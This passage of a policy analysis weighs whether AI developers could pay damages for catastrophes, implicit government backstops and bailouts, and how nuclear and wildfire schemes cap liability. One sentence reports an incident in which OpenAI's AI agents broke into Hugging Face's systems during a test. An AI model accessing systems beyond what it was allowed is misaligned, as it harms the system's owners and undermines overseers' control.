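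Trout had argued that inability to pay was the main problem with developers' incentives. To his surprise, the test changed his mind, and he now puts more weight on competition and overconfidence. His conclusion is reasonable for losses of up to $20 billion, and Anthropic's new wealth strengthens it. But he chose a figure that insurers could cover, and the worst disasters would cost far more.

### From Hurricane Katrina to Covid-19

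Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage, more than six times Trout's figure, and Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times that figure. The table gives a rough judgment of which losses each developer could pay if a court held it liable for the full amount.

| Loss | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (the copyright settlement) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
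| $20 billion (Trout's test) | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Probably only with SpaceX's money |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | Only if it stayed in business | Unlikely | Probably | Probably, over several years | Only if SpaceX raised the money |
| $1 trillion | No | No | Perhaps, if its other businesses kept their value | Less likely than Google | No |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19) | No | No | No | No | No |

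Anthropic's ability to pay for a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina would depend on whether it kept its customers. Paying $125 billion would leave it with about $75 billion and hundreds of billions in future computing bills. It could keep paying those bills from its revenue if customers stayed, but if they left, it could go bankrupt before it had finished paying the victims.

Large lawsuits can take years, and Anthropic could spend much of its cash on computing power before a court reached a judgment. OpenAI's resources could also change greatly in that time, since it expects to use up $85 billion over 2026 and 2027. A cap based on a company's latest accounts could be badly out of date by the time the company had to pay.

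No developer has enough cash to cover a $1 trillion loss. Google and Meta have the best chance of paying much of it, because they could borrow against their other businesses or give victims shares in them. Even so, each would have to hand over a large part of the company.

No developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The latest valuations of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX add up to about $4.5 trillion, less than a third of the pandemic's $16 trillion cost, and such a disaster would wipe out much of that value. The developer might owe less than the full cost, because much of a pandemic's cost is lost income, and American courts often refuse to award damages for lost income to people who suffered no injury or property damage. Even if the courts awarded damages for only a tenth of the losses, the developer would owe $1.6 trillion, eight times the cash that Anthropic might have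 today.

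## Does tougher liability shift risk onto the government?

If a developer couldn't pay for a disaster, the victims would probably turn to the government. The expectation that the government will pay when a company can't, even though no law says so, is called an implicit state backstop. This expectation has led to two opposite claims about AI. One is that tough liability would bankrupt developers, and the government would then have to rescue them. The other, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made in September 2026, is that shielding developers from liability would make the government responsible. Which claim is right depends largely on how much a rescue would cost.

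### How the government ends up paying

Public help can go to the victims of a disaster or to the company that caused it. Victims may receive emergency services, shelter and money for rebuilding. Congress provided more than $100 billion after Hurricane Katrina and the other Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005. For a company, the government may lend it money, buy its shares or take over its operations. Trout adds that favourable government contracts can work as a subsidy if they are meant to help an important industry recover.

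The cost of rescuing a company can vary widely. The insurer AIG came close to collapse in 2008, partly because it had guaranteed other firms against losses on mortgage debt. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury committed about $182 billion to it and took most of its shares. They eventually recovered everything they had put in, plus about $23 billion. The Treasury also put about $50 billion into General Motors and lost more than $10 billion of it. AIG's old shareholders kept about a fifth of their company at first, while those of General Motors lost everything.

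A government might prefer to announce in advance that it will never step in after a disaster, but Trout argues that governments can't credibly commit to refusing help to disaster victims or to a critical part of the economy. Suppose that losing a developer's services would cost the country $80 billion, and that a rescue would cost $20 billion. Before any disaster, the government would want the developer to expect no help, so that it stays careful. Afterwards, refusing a rescue would cost $60 billion more than providing one, so a developer that can work this out will ignore the announcement.

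Economists call the resulting loss of caution charity hazard. It is a form of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. An insurer can charge a risky customer more, but Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments often charge nothing for their implicit promise to cover losses. They do charge for some explicit backstops, such as federal flood insurance. Trout also notes that the backstop would fail if AI caused human extinction, because the government would be as unable to pay as the developer.

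Governments don't always end up paying for the damage a company causes. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that public charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. But BP, the main company involved, was rich enough to pay for the damage over time, so the spill is little evidence of what a government would do if the company responsible ran out of money.

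### The argument that liability shifts the risk

Trout wants developers to carry insurance or pay fees in advance, and he doesn't conclude from this that they should owe less. But his point about rescues can be combined with the problem of insolvency to make a case against tough liability, which is reconstructed below.

1. An AI model causes a disaster, and a court orders its developer to pay more than it owns.
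2. The developer becomes insolvent.
3. So many businesses and public agencies rely on its models that the government can't let it close.
4. The government pays to keep it running, and taxpayers bear a cost that the court meant the developer to bear.
5. Developers foresee the rescue and take less care.

If all this is true, taxpayers might do better with liability capped at an amount the developer could pay, because the developer would then stay in business without public help.

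The argument depends on a court making the huge award. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. A developer that wins in court owes nothing, which leaves the victims in the same position as under a liability shield.

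An insolvent developer could also keep serving its customers in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The government would need to step in only if the developer couldn't raise enough money to operate during the bankruptcy, or if customers and staff left before it ended.

### Bessent's opposite claim

Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026 that AI developers were asking for an exemption from liability, which he called "a blank check on liability", and that Congress shouldn't consider it. He said the best guarantee of safety was to make the creators liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026).

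Six days later, Bessent said on CNBC that the administration could not absolve the developers and declare that "the government's going to take responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He called a liability shield good business for the companies and bad business for the American people. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

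Bessent's account of what the developers wanted was only partly accurate. Three days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the leading developers to slow down together. He did ask for a waiver, but "for antitrust reasons", according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the waiver would have let developers discuss safety standards without being accused of collusion. It wouldn't have reduced what they owed to people their models had harmed. In June he had asked for stricter rules, including mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

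Bessent told Congress that the developers were offering to slow down in return for a waiver on liability. His account combines Amodei's proposal with a kind of protection that OpenAI had supported in an Illinois bill. The bill would shield developers from liability for some "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't think an antitrust waiver was necessary.

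Bessent's reasoning doesn't depend on who asked for what. A liability shield would leave the loss with the victims. The government wouldn't become legally liable in the developer's place, and would cover only as much of the loss as it chose to. But the victims would have nobody to sue, so the government would probably face more pressure to help them.

Shielding a company from liability can also be a kind of bailout. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* uses a classification by the legal scholar Cheryl Block, who counts relief from taxes or other legal obligations as a covert bailout. After a disaster, Congress could rescue an insolvent developer by passing a law that reduced what it owed. This would cost the Treasury nothing at first, because the victims would bear the loss by receiving less compensation. Developers may therefore doubt a threat of unlimited liability,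 just as they doubt a promise of no rescue, because Congress could abandon either one after a disaster.

In October, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. But it has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Regulatory liability usually means penalties owed to the government, so this relief might not affect victims' claims.

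### An invented $200 billion disaster

Suppose an AI model causes $200 billion of harm. Its developer has $50 billion in realisable assets, meaning what its property would fetch for creditors after the disaster, along with $1 billion of insurance and no other debts. The table compares four rules. It assumes that a court holds the developer responsible wherever the law allows, and that the government covers half of whatever the victims can't collect. The figures exclude any rescue of the developer.

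| Rule | Developer and insurers pay | Government relief | Victims' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | $0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $20 billion cap | $20 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Unlimited liability | $51 billion | $74.5 billion | $74.5 billion |
| Unlimited liability, with $20 billion of required cover | $70 billion | $65 billion | $65 billion |

Without a rescue, the government pays less under each tougher rule, because every dollar the developer or its insurers pay saves the government 50 cents. Bessent is right about this part. The government pays the most under the shield, even though the developer stays solvent.

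Under the $20 billion cap, insurance pays $1 billion and the developer pays $19 billion, which leaves the developer with $31 billion. Under unlimited liability, the developer loses everything, so the victims collect $31 billion more and the government spends $15.5 billion less on relief. Unlimited liability therefore costs the government more than the cap only if it leads to a rescue that costs more than $15.5 billion.

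This threshold depends on how generous the government is to victims.

| Share of victims' unpaid losses that the government relieves | Rescue cost above which the cap is cheaper for the government |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 25% | $7.75 billion |
| 50% | $15.5 billion |
| 75% | $23.25 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

If the government doesn't compensate victims, it saves nothing when they collect more from the developer, so even a cheap rescue of the developer leaves it worse off. The Treasury therefore has the strongest case for a cap when the government does least for the victims. But the victims would be $31 billion worse off under the cap, so even if a finance ministry preferred it, that wouldn't make it better for the country.

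The rescue cost in these tables is what the government loses after it has sold its shares and collected on its loans. By this measure, the rescue of General Motors cost a little over $10 billion and the rescue of AIG made a profit, so neither would have reached the $15.5 billion threshold. But both results were partly luck, because markets recovered and the companies still had products that people wanted. A developer whose model had just caused a catastrophe might never be worth much again.

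The developer might also need a rescue under the cap. It would have $31 billion left, but its customers could still leave after the disaster. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 40% under the cap and 90% under unlimited liability. Only the difference of 50 percentage points is due to the liability rule, so a $20 billion rescue would add $10 billion more to the government's expected bill under unlimited liability than under the cap. A rescue would have to cost more than $31 billion before the cap became cheaper for the government.

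Unlimited liability looks much worse for taxpayers if the government pays the damages as well. Suppose it saves the developer by paying all of the $149 billion still owed to victims. It then spends $59 billion more than under the cap, and still has to fund a company with no assets. Most of the extra spending on damages goes to the victims, who are fully compensated instead of losing $90 billion.

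A government can keep a company in business without paying the people it harmed. When General Motors went through bankruptcy, a new company bought the good parts of the business with the Treasury's money. The new company took on responsibility for accidents that happened after the sale, but most people already injured in the old company's cars had to claim against what the old company left behind. They were treated as unsecured creditors usually are, and the Treasury spent far less than if it had paid everyone.

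### Is any developer too important to lose?

Trout names two conditions for charity hazard in the AI industry. The catastrophe must be large enough to prompt an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as critical to the economy or national security. He thinks the risks that experts warn about meet the first condition, and that the second is increasingly likely to be met.

Officials at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large-scale emergency, according to an Axios report cited in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that shuts down access to financial services, the internet or even power and water, though Axios didn't cite specific sources. The government would almost certainly help the people affected by such an attack, but it might not help the company whose model the attackers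 had used.

The government also appears to consider AI critical. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in late 2025 that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. A government that believes this would find it hard to let a leading developer close.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, disagrees. It argues in a report that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the American economy, and that the failure of technology companies wouldn't spread through the financial system as bank failures do. The first claim has become harder to defend since the report came out in the first half of 2026. The report put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, about a quarter of what investors thought the company was worth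 in November. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4 billion, and the company took in more than four times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The government might have more time to prepare for an AI developer's failure than for a bank's. A bank can fail within days because its depositors and lenders can demand their money at once, which leaves officials little time to consider alternatives to a rescue. A lawsuit over an AI disaster could take years, so the government would have time to arrange for hospitals or defence agencies to switch suppliers, unless customers and lenders abandoned the developer before the case ended.

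An AI developer's failure could still spread to other companies. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes how the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another, so trouble at one can quickly reach the rest. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. If it stopped paying, some suppliers might struggle to repay their lenders. The government might then want to rescue the suppliers or lenders, even if it could do without Anthropic's models.

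Whether customers could do without a failed developer's models depends on the alternatives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders describe the best models as largely similar and say that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind. If so, most of the failed developer's customers could switch to a competitor within weeks or months. The AI industry may well be too important to lose even though each company in it is replaceable. A disaster that made people distrust every developer's models would be harder to deal with, because customers would have no alternative they trusted.

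Politics could also make a rescue less likely. The Open Markets Institute finds that governments usually justify bailouts by saying that the company is important and that it deserves help, for instance because it was the innocent victim of an outside shock. A developer whose carelessness had caused a catastrophe would be a poor candidate. Trout argues that, for the industry as a whole, the more likely an AI disaster is to bring a regulatory backlash, the less likely it is to bring a bailout. But the government rescued AIG in 2008, even though AIG was not an innocent victim, because officials feared that its collapse would bring down other firms.

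The government might rescue a single developer after a court award, but this is far from certain. A rescue is most likely if few other companies could replace the developer, or if its unpaid debts would bring down companies that the government can't let fail.

### What happens to the chance of a disaster

So far we have assumed that a disaster is equally likely under every liability rule. But liability is supposed to make developers more careful, and if it does, the government also saves money because it has fewer disasters to pay for.

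Suppose the $200 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year under the cap. The government's expected relief bill is then $900 million a year (1% of $90 billion). If unlimited liability reduced the chance to 0.9%, the expected bill would be about $670 million a year, plus 0.9% of the cost of any rescue. The cap would be cheaper for the government only if the rescue cost more than $25.5 billion. The table gives this threshold for other changes in the risk. As before, it assumes that the government covers half of the victims' unpaid losses and that a rescue happens only under unlimited liability.

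| Chance of disaster under unlimited liability, compared with the cap | Rescue cost above which the cap is cheaper for the government |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | $7.3 billion |
| The same | $15.5 billion |
| 10% lower | $25.5 billion |
| 25% lower | $45.5 billion |
| 50% lower | $105.5 billion |

Even a modest gain in safety makes a large difference. If unlimited liability halved the risk, the rescue would have to cost more than twice what the developer owned.

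The developer would stand to lose $50 billion of its own money instead of $19 billion. On the curve that fits Baker's results, the risk that remains after a company's safety spending is inversely proportional to what the company stands to lose, so the chance of disaster would fall by 62%. On a curve where doubling the safety spending halves the risk, the chance would fall by 38%. Both figures assume that the developer considers only what it would pay in damages and spends something on safety under either rule.

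Those assumptions probably exaggerate the gain. If the disaster would destroy the developer's business under any liability rule, raising the damages from $19 billion to $50 billion would matter much less to its owners. Competition and overconfidence would still weaken its incentives.

But the risk of insolvency can also make a company careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm at risk of insolvency may take more care than one that could pay for all the harm, as long as accidents are the main threat to its survival. OpenAI is losing a lot of money, so poor profits may threaten it more than accidents do, and that kind of threat makes a firm less careful.

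A rescue could reverse the gain only if the owners expected to benefit from it. Suppose they think a rescue would let them keep their full $50 billion. They would lose $19 billion for certain under the cap, whereas under unlimited liability they would lose $50 billion if no rescue came and nothing if it did. Their expected loss would be smaller under unlimited liability only if they put the chance of such a rescue above 62%.

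Past rescues give owners little reason for that much confidence. General Motors' shareholders lost everything. AIG's shareholders gave up about four-fifths of the company, and the same loss would cost the hypothetical developer's owners $40 billion, twice the cap. Liability would therefore encourage recklessness through the prospect of rescue only if a rescue were both very likely and unusually generous to the owners.

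A government rescue that ruined a company's shareholders might still spare its managers and lenders. Managers could keep their jobs unless the government dismissed them. Lenders who expected to be repaid would charge less interest and ask fewer questions about safety. To preserve the incentive to prevent harm, the government would have to make both groups bear losses too.

### Saving the business without saving its owners

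Several writers have proposed ways for the government to preserve the useful parts of a failed AI developer while its investors take the loss. They mostly had a collapse of the AI market in mind, but the same methods could apply if a court award caused the failure.

The mildest option is a loan that lets the developer keep operating during bankruptcy. Its victims and other creditors could then take shares in the reorganised company, leaving the old shareholders with nothing. The government would probably get its money back, because lenders who finance a bankrupt company usually insist on being repaid first. But repaying the government first protects taxpayers partly at the victims' expense. If the developer spent a $5 billion loan on running costs and never earned it back, the victims would have $5 billion less to share.

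Ramzanali opposes bailouts for AI companies, related technology companies and financial firms. If the government does provide relief, he wants the public to get something in return, such as shares. If the government put $25 billion into the invented developer and later sold its shares for $15 billion, the rescue would cost $10 billion, which is below the $15.5 billion threshold even if unlimited liability did nothing for safety. Ramzanali would also turn data centres that nobody else wanted into a public cloud service, which would preserve the computing power but not the companies.

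Schneier and Sanders would go further and nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they failed in the financial markets. Publicly managed laboratories would develop the models, and a body similar to an electricity or water utility would run the computers. Investors and executives would get no payout, and staff who stayed would earn civil service pay. Schneier and Sanders consider the companies too valuable to the public to let collapse, though they doubt either can be profitable.

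Nationalising a developer wouldn't cancel the damages it owes. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The owners of an insolvent developer would have little to claim, but the victims, as its creditors, would have a claim on its assets. In the example, the government might pay $50 billion for assets worth $50 billion, and that money would go to the victims. Whether taxpayers lost anything would depend on how well the government ran the business afterwards and how many researchers stayed on for lower pay.

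The government would also become responsible for future accidents, so this proposal moves the risk onto the government more clearly than any of the others. People can sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees, but federal law doesn't allow strict liability or punitive damages in those cases, and it exempts many policy decisions. If the laboratory became an ordinary federal agency, the next victims might therefore have a weaker right to sue, though against a much richer defendant.

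Another approach is to forbid bailouts in advance, though banking law shows that this has limits. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created a procedure for closing large financial companies and barred the use of taxpayers' money to save a company that had entered it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators used an exception in a separate banking law to protect all its depositors, including those with more than the $250,000 insurance limit. The shareholders got nothing, and other banks later paid a special fee to cover the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits.

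An AI law could similarly let the government help a failed developer's customers but require that its shareholders be wiped out. This rule would be easier to keep than a complete ban on public help, which would be hard to believe because it would require the government to abandon hospitals that depended on the developer's models. It would also preserve most of the incentive to prevent disasters, because the owners would lose their whole investment whether or not the models stayed online. To make this practical, a developer could prepare for someone else to run its models, much as large banks must write plans for their own failure.

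If the government followed such a rule, unlimited liability probably wouldn't cost it more than a cap would. The risk-shifting argument is strongest when the government has no plan and must choose quickly between paying everyone and letting an essential service stop.

### OpenAI's "backstop" for data centres

A separate dispute about financing has also caused confusion over the word "backstop." In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for investments in AI infrastructure. According to the Open Markets Institute, she cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry.

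A backstop for infrastructure would protect the people who finance data centres if a developer couldn't pay its bills, but it would not compensate people injured by an AI model. It would usually be a loan guarantee, which is an explicit promise rather than just an expectation. If the government had to pay, the most likely reason would be that demand for AI had fallen short, not that there had been an accident or lawsuit.

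Such a guarantee could still affect who pays for a disaster. Suppose the government had guaranteed $40 billion of loans for data centres that a separate company built and leased to the invented developer. An unlimited damages award bankrupts the developer, which stops paying rent, and the data centre company defaults on the loans. If the data centres sell for $20 billion, the government owes the lenders the other $20 billion. That is more than the $15.5 billion that unlimited liability saves the government in relief to victims. The cap would now cost the government less, assuming the developer would have survived under it and the risk of disaster was the same.

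## How have other industries limited liabilities too large for one company?

Nuclear accidents, wildfires, oil spills, rocket crashes and terrorist attacks can cost more than one company or its insurer could pay. In each case, American law limits the company's or insurer's share. The rest falls on other companies in the industry, customers, taxpayers or the victims, depending on the scheme.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

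In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, but insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. Utilities and equipment makers said they wouldn't take part without a limit on their liability. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. After an accident, private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government up to $500 million more. Nobody would owe anything above $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, recounts this history in a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021).

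The government's promise was an explicit state backstop, for which reactor owners paid a small fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce. For a large reactor producing 3 million kilowatts, the fee was $90,000 a year. That would cover the government's expected cost only if the chance of a full $500 million payout was below about 1 in 5,600 a year.

Private money has since replaced the federal promise to pay for accidents at large reactors. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, will sell. The average premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

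If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to $158 million for each reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the industry's total liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates. (The country has 94 licensed reactors, and a closed one in California still takes part.)

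The table shows how the scheme would divide the cost of three accidents. The smallest is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which the table uses the amount insurers paid. The largest is the costliest accident that the NRC's draft report lists for five American plants.

| Damage to the public | Plant's insurance pays | Owners pay for each reactor | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | $0 | $0 |
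| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | $0 |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $40.5 billion |

The Act commits Congress to consider further help when damage exceeds the cap, but it doesn't specify a source of funds. Victims would therefore bear the last $40.5 billion unless Congress voted to pay it. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther, who study catastrophe insurance, think the government would almost certainly fill the gap (*Environment and Energy*). If so, the government implicitly insures the uncovered damage and receives almost nothing for it. Owners of large reactors still pay a fee of at least $100 a year, left over from the old federal promise, and the NRC spends about $45 to collect it.

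In return for the cap, victims can claim compensation much more easily. The reactor's owner is liable for the whole accident, even if a supplier caused it. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Its liability is then much like strict liability, because victims need to prove only their injury, that the radiation caused it, and what it cost them.

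The nuclear insurers argue that the cap also makes the shared payments possible. Their representative suggested at a 2002 Senate hearing that very few utilities would agree to pay for an accident at someone else's plant if the amount were unlimited. The argument is persuasive for voluntary arrangements, but the payments are a condition of holding a licence, so Congress could require them even without a cap. The main danger of unlimited payments is that they could bankrupt the companies that hadn't had an accident.

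### How the federal share disappeared

Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, at up to $5 million a reactor, so the pool grew as more reactors were licensed. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' $400 million and the plant's own $160 million of insurance added up to the original cap of $560 million. The federal promise for large reactors then ended, and the government had never paid a claim under it. Congress later raised the payments, which also raised the cap.

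Reactor owners owe the shared payments only after an accident, and they don't set the money aside beforehand. They owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take seven years, and some victims might have to wait for compensation.

The yearly limit depends more than any other part of the scheme on what companies can afford. The NRC's draft report tested utilities' accounts and found that they could manage yearly payments of $20 million to $50 million. Above that, small companies and owners of several reactors might fail to pay. Some owners are limited liability companies set up to hold a plant, and these subsidiaries may have little money of their own. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined whether such companies could pay their share, then up to $95.8 million for each plant.

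No American accident has yet required the shared payments, so 97% of the promised money would come from an untested source. The plant's own insurance worked well at Three Mile Island. Insurers opened a claims office within a day after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuees and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers spent $71 million in total, with $42 million going to claims and $29 million to legal and other expenses.

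Insurers have handled smaller claims less efficiently. From 1957 to 2018, they spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, and about $371 million of that went to expenses.

### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against damage above it. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this saving at up to $33 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found an error in that work in 1998, and correcting it cut the estimate to about a tenth.

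Heyes later warned against trusting either figure. Both studies estimated the cost of insuring large accidents from the premiums for small ones, which assumes that insurers know how likely large accidents are. He wrote in *Regulation* (2002) that nobody knows this, and called the problem "symmetric ignorance".

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineers' estimates of accident risks instead. In 2008 it put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year for each reactor. The office describes an accident that would do $500 billion of damage and would be expected three times in 100 million years. That accident accounts for only $15,000 of the yearly subsidy, so more likely accidents presumably make up the rest. The office added that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new reactor by only 1%.

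The NRC estimates that the $56.8 billion accident in the table, at the Fermi plant in Michigan, has about a 1 in 139,000 chance of happening each year. Insuring the uncovered $40.5 billion would therefore cost roughly $290,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. But engineers may underestimate the risk. In roughly 20,000 combined years of operation, the world's reactors have had two disasters much larger than Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the chance of the Fermi accident were 1 in 10,000 a year, the same cover would cost about $4 million a year.

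A private insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because it would have to hold enough capital to pay for the accident. So the subsidy is probably at least several hundred thousand dollars a year for each reactor and could be several million.

### Did the cap weaken safety?

Heyes argues that limiting liability must have raised the risk of a major accident at least a little, because owners have less to lose from one. An economist who made the same argument in a Canadian court case said he couldn't estimate how much the risk had risen.

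Two things limit the effect. An accident is very expensive for the owner, even if the owner pays the public nothing. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers spent on claims by the public. The NRC also sets safety rules and can refuse a licence, so owners have less freedom to skimp on safety. But Heyes is sceptical of relying on regulators, and Heal and Kunreuther cite evidence that the NRC has been too close to the industry.

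How the shared payments are divided may matter more than the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how soon a utility would install a safety system that cut its yearly accident risk from 0.03% to 0.027%. The NRC had required such systems but had not set a common deadline.

| Maximum payment after an accident | Discount for installing the system | Delay before installation |
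|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 3.81 years |
| $65 million | None | 3.58 years |
| $65 million | 30% | 1.65 years |

Making the payment 13 times as large brings installation forward by less than three months, but adding the discount brings it forward by almost two years. This is because a utility pays for accidents at every plant, while its safety system prevents accidents only at its own. With a $65 million payment, the system saves the utility about $2,000 a year in expected payments. A 30% discount would save it $19.5 million after an accident at any of the country's 100 or so reactors. With a 3% chance of such an accident each year, the discount is worth about $585,000 a year.

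In the 1980s, Congress considered a bill that would have let the NRC charge less for safer reactors, but the payments are still equal today. In 1987, a plant's safety record could lower the premium for its own insurance by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. On today's average premium, those adjustments would be only a few hundred thousand dollars.

Equal payments give owners a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. The institute once showed a utility's board a series of warnings that managers had ignored, and the board dismissed two top executives. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) reports a relationship between nuclear insurance and safety. But stricter regulation and the fear of losing public support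 after Three Mile Island also encouraged safety, so the improvement wasn't due to the insurance scheme alone.

The cap has probably done little harm to safety, mainly because a strong regulator oversees the industry. A similar cap would be riskier in an industry without such a regulator.

### Japan's experience without a cap

Japan placed no limit on the liability of nuclear operators, but Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, couldn't pay for the 2011 disaster. Damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, and broader estimates of the total cost exceed $200 billion. The government set up an institution to fund compensation, backed by about $60 billion in government bonds and contributions from other nuclear utilities. In return, Tepco agreed not to seek an upper limit on what it paid victims. The government took majority control of the company in 2012.

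Unlimited liability did lead to a rescue, as supporters of shielding developers would predict, but a cap wouldn't have kept the government out. According to the Congressional Research Service, liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion. Under that cap, at least $42 billion of the damage would still have fallen on victims or taxpayers. Japan also ended up with something close to the American scheme, in which rival companies help to pay, but had to arrange it during the crisis.

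### California's wildfire rules

California has gone furthest in tying a company's losses to its finances. State courts hold an electric utility strictly liable for property damage if its equipment starts a fire, reasoning that the utility serves the public and can spread the cost among its customers. But the state's utility regulator lets the utility pass that cost on to customers only if it ran its network prudently, and otherwise the shareholders pay.

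This rule threatened the survival of PG&E, the state's largest utility, after fires in 2017 and 2018. The worst, the 2018 Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of wildfire insurance for that year and expected claims of more than $30 billion. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in January 2019.

PG&E kept supplying electricity throughout its bankruptcy. It settled the wildfire claims for $25.5 billion, of which $13.5 billion went to a trust for people who had lost homes or relatives. Another $11 billion went to insurers that had already paid their customers and to investors who had bought insurers' claims. Half of the trust's money was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended on the company's share price. The trust eventually paid about 70% of what it judged each victim was owed. Creditors are normally paid in full before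 shareholders keep anything, but PG&E's old shareholders kept part of the company because the victims had voted to accept the settlement.

The legislature had already tried to prevent such a collapse. A 2018 law, Senate Bill 901, told the regulator to work out the most a utility could pay for the 2017 fires without harming its customers or its ability to provide safe service. Suppose a utility owed $10 billion for fires it had carelessly caused, and the regulator found it could afford $6 billion. Victims could still claim the full $10 billion, but shareholders would pay only $6 billion of it, and customers would pay the other $4 billion through a charge on their bills.

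The regulator's test added up how much more a utility could borrow while keeping an investment-grade credit rating and any spare cash it had, and the regulator could adjust the result. It refused to apply the test to a company in bankruptcy because it couldn't judge what the company could afford until the case was over, so the test didn't help PG&E when it was in the most trouble. In 2021, after the bankruptcy, the regulator used the test to let PG&E raise $7.5 billion through bonds that customers repay through a charge. PG&E promised customers credits intended to cancel out that charge.

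A 2019 law, Assembly Bill 1054, replaced this calculation with a simpler limit for later fires. It created a $21 billion fund, half from utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. The fund pays claims above $1 billion, or above the utility's required insurance if that is higher. If the regulator finds that the utility acted imprudently, the utility must repay the fund, but its repayments over any three years can't exceed 20% of the shareholders' equity in its power lines.

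For a utility with $20 billion of such equity, the limit is $4 billion. If it carelessly caused a $9 billion fire, its insurance would pay $1 billion and the fund $8 billion. The utility would then repay the fund $4 billion, and the fund would lose the rest. This equity is an accounting figure that the regulator already uses to set electricity prices, so a fall in the share price after a fire doesn't lower the limit. A utility loses the protection if it acted with conscious or wilful disregard for safety, or if it had no valid safety certificate from the state. These conditions give utilities a reason to take precautions that the state can check before a fire.

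The fund has turned out to be small for the risk. After the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, its administrator warned that claims against Southern California Edison could use up all the money. That September, the legislature agreed to raise another $18 billion, again from utilities and their customers. If the fund runs out, the utility still owes the victims, and the state hasn't promised to pay. California has kept most of the risk away from taxpayers, but many of them pay into the fund as electricity customers.

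### Oil spills, space launches and terrorism

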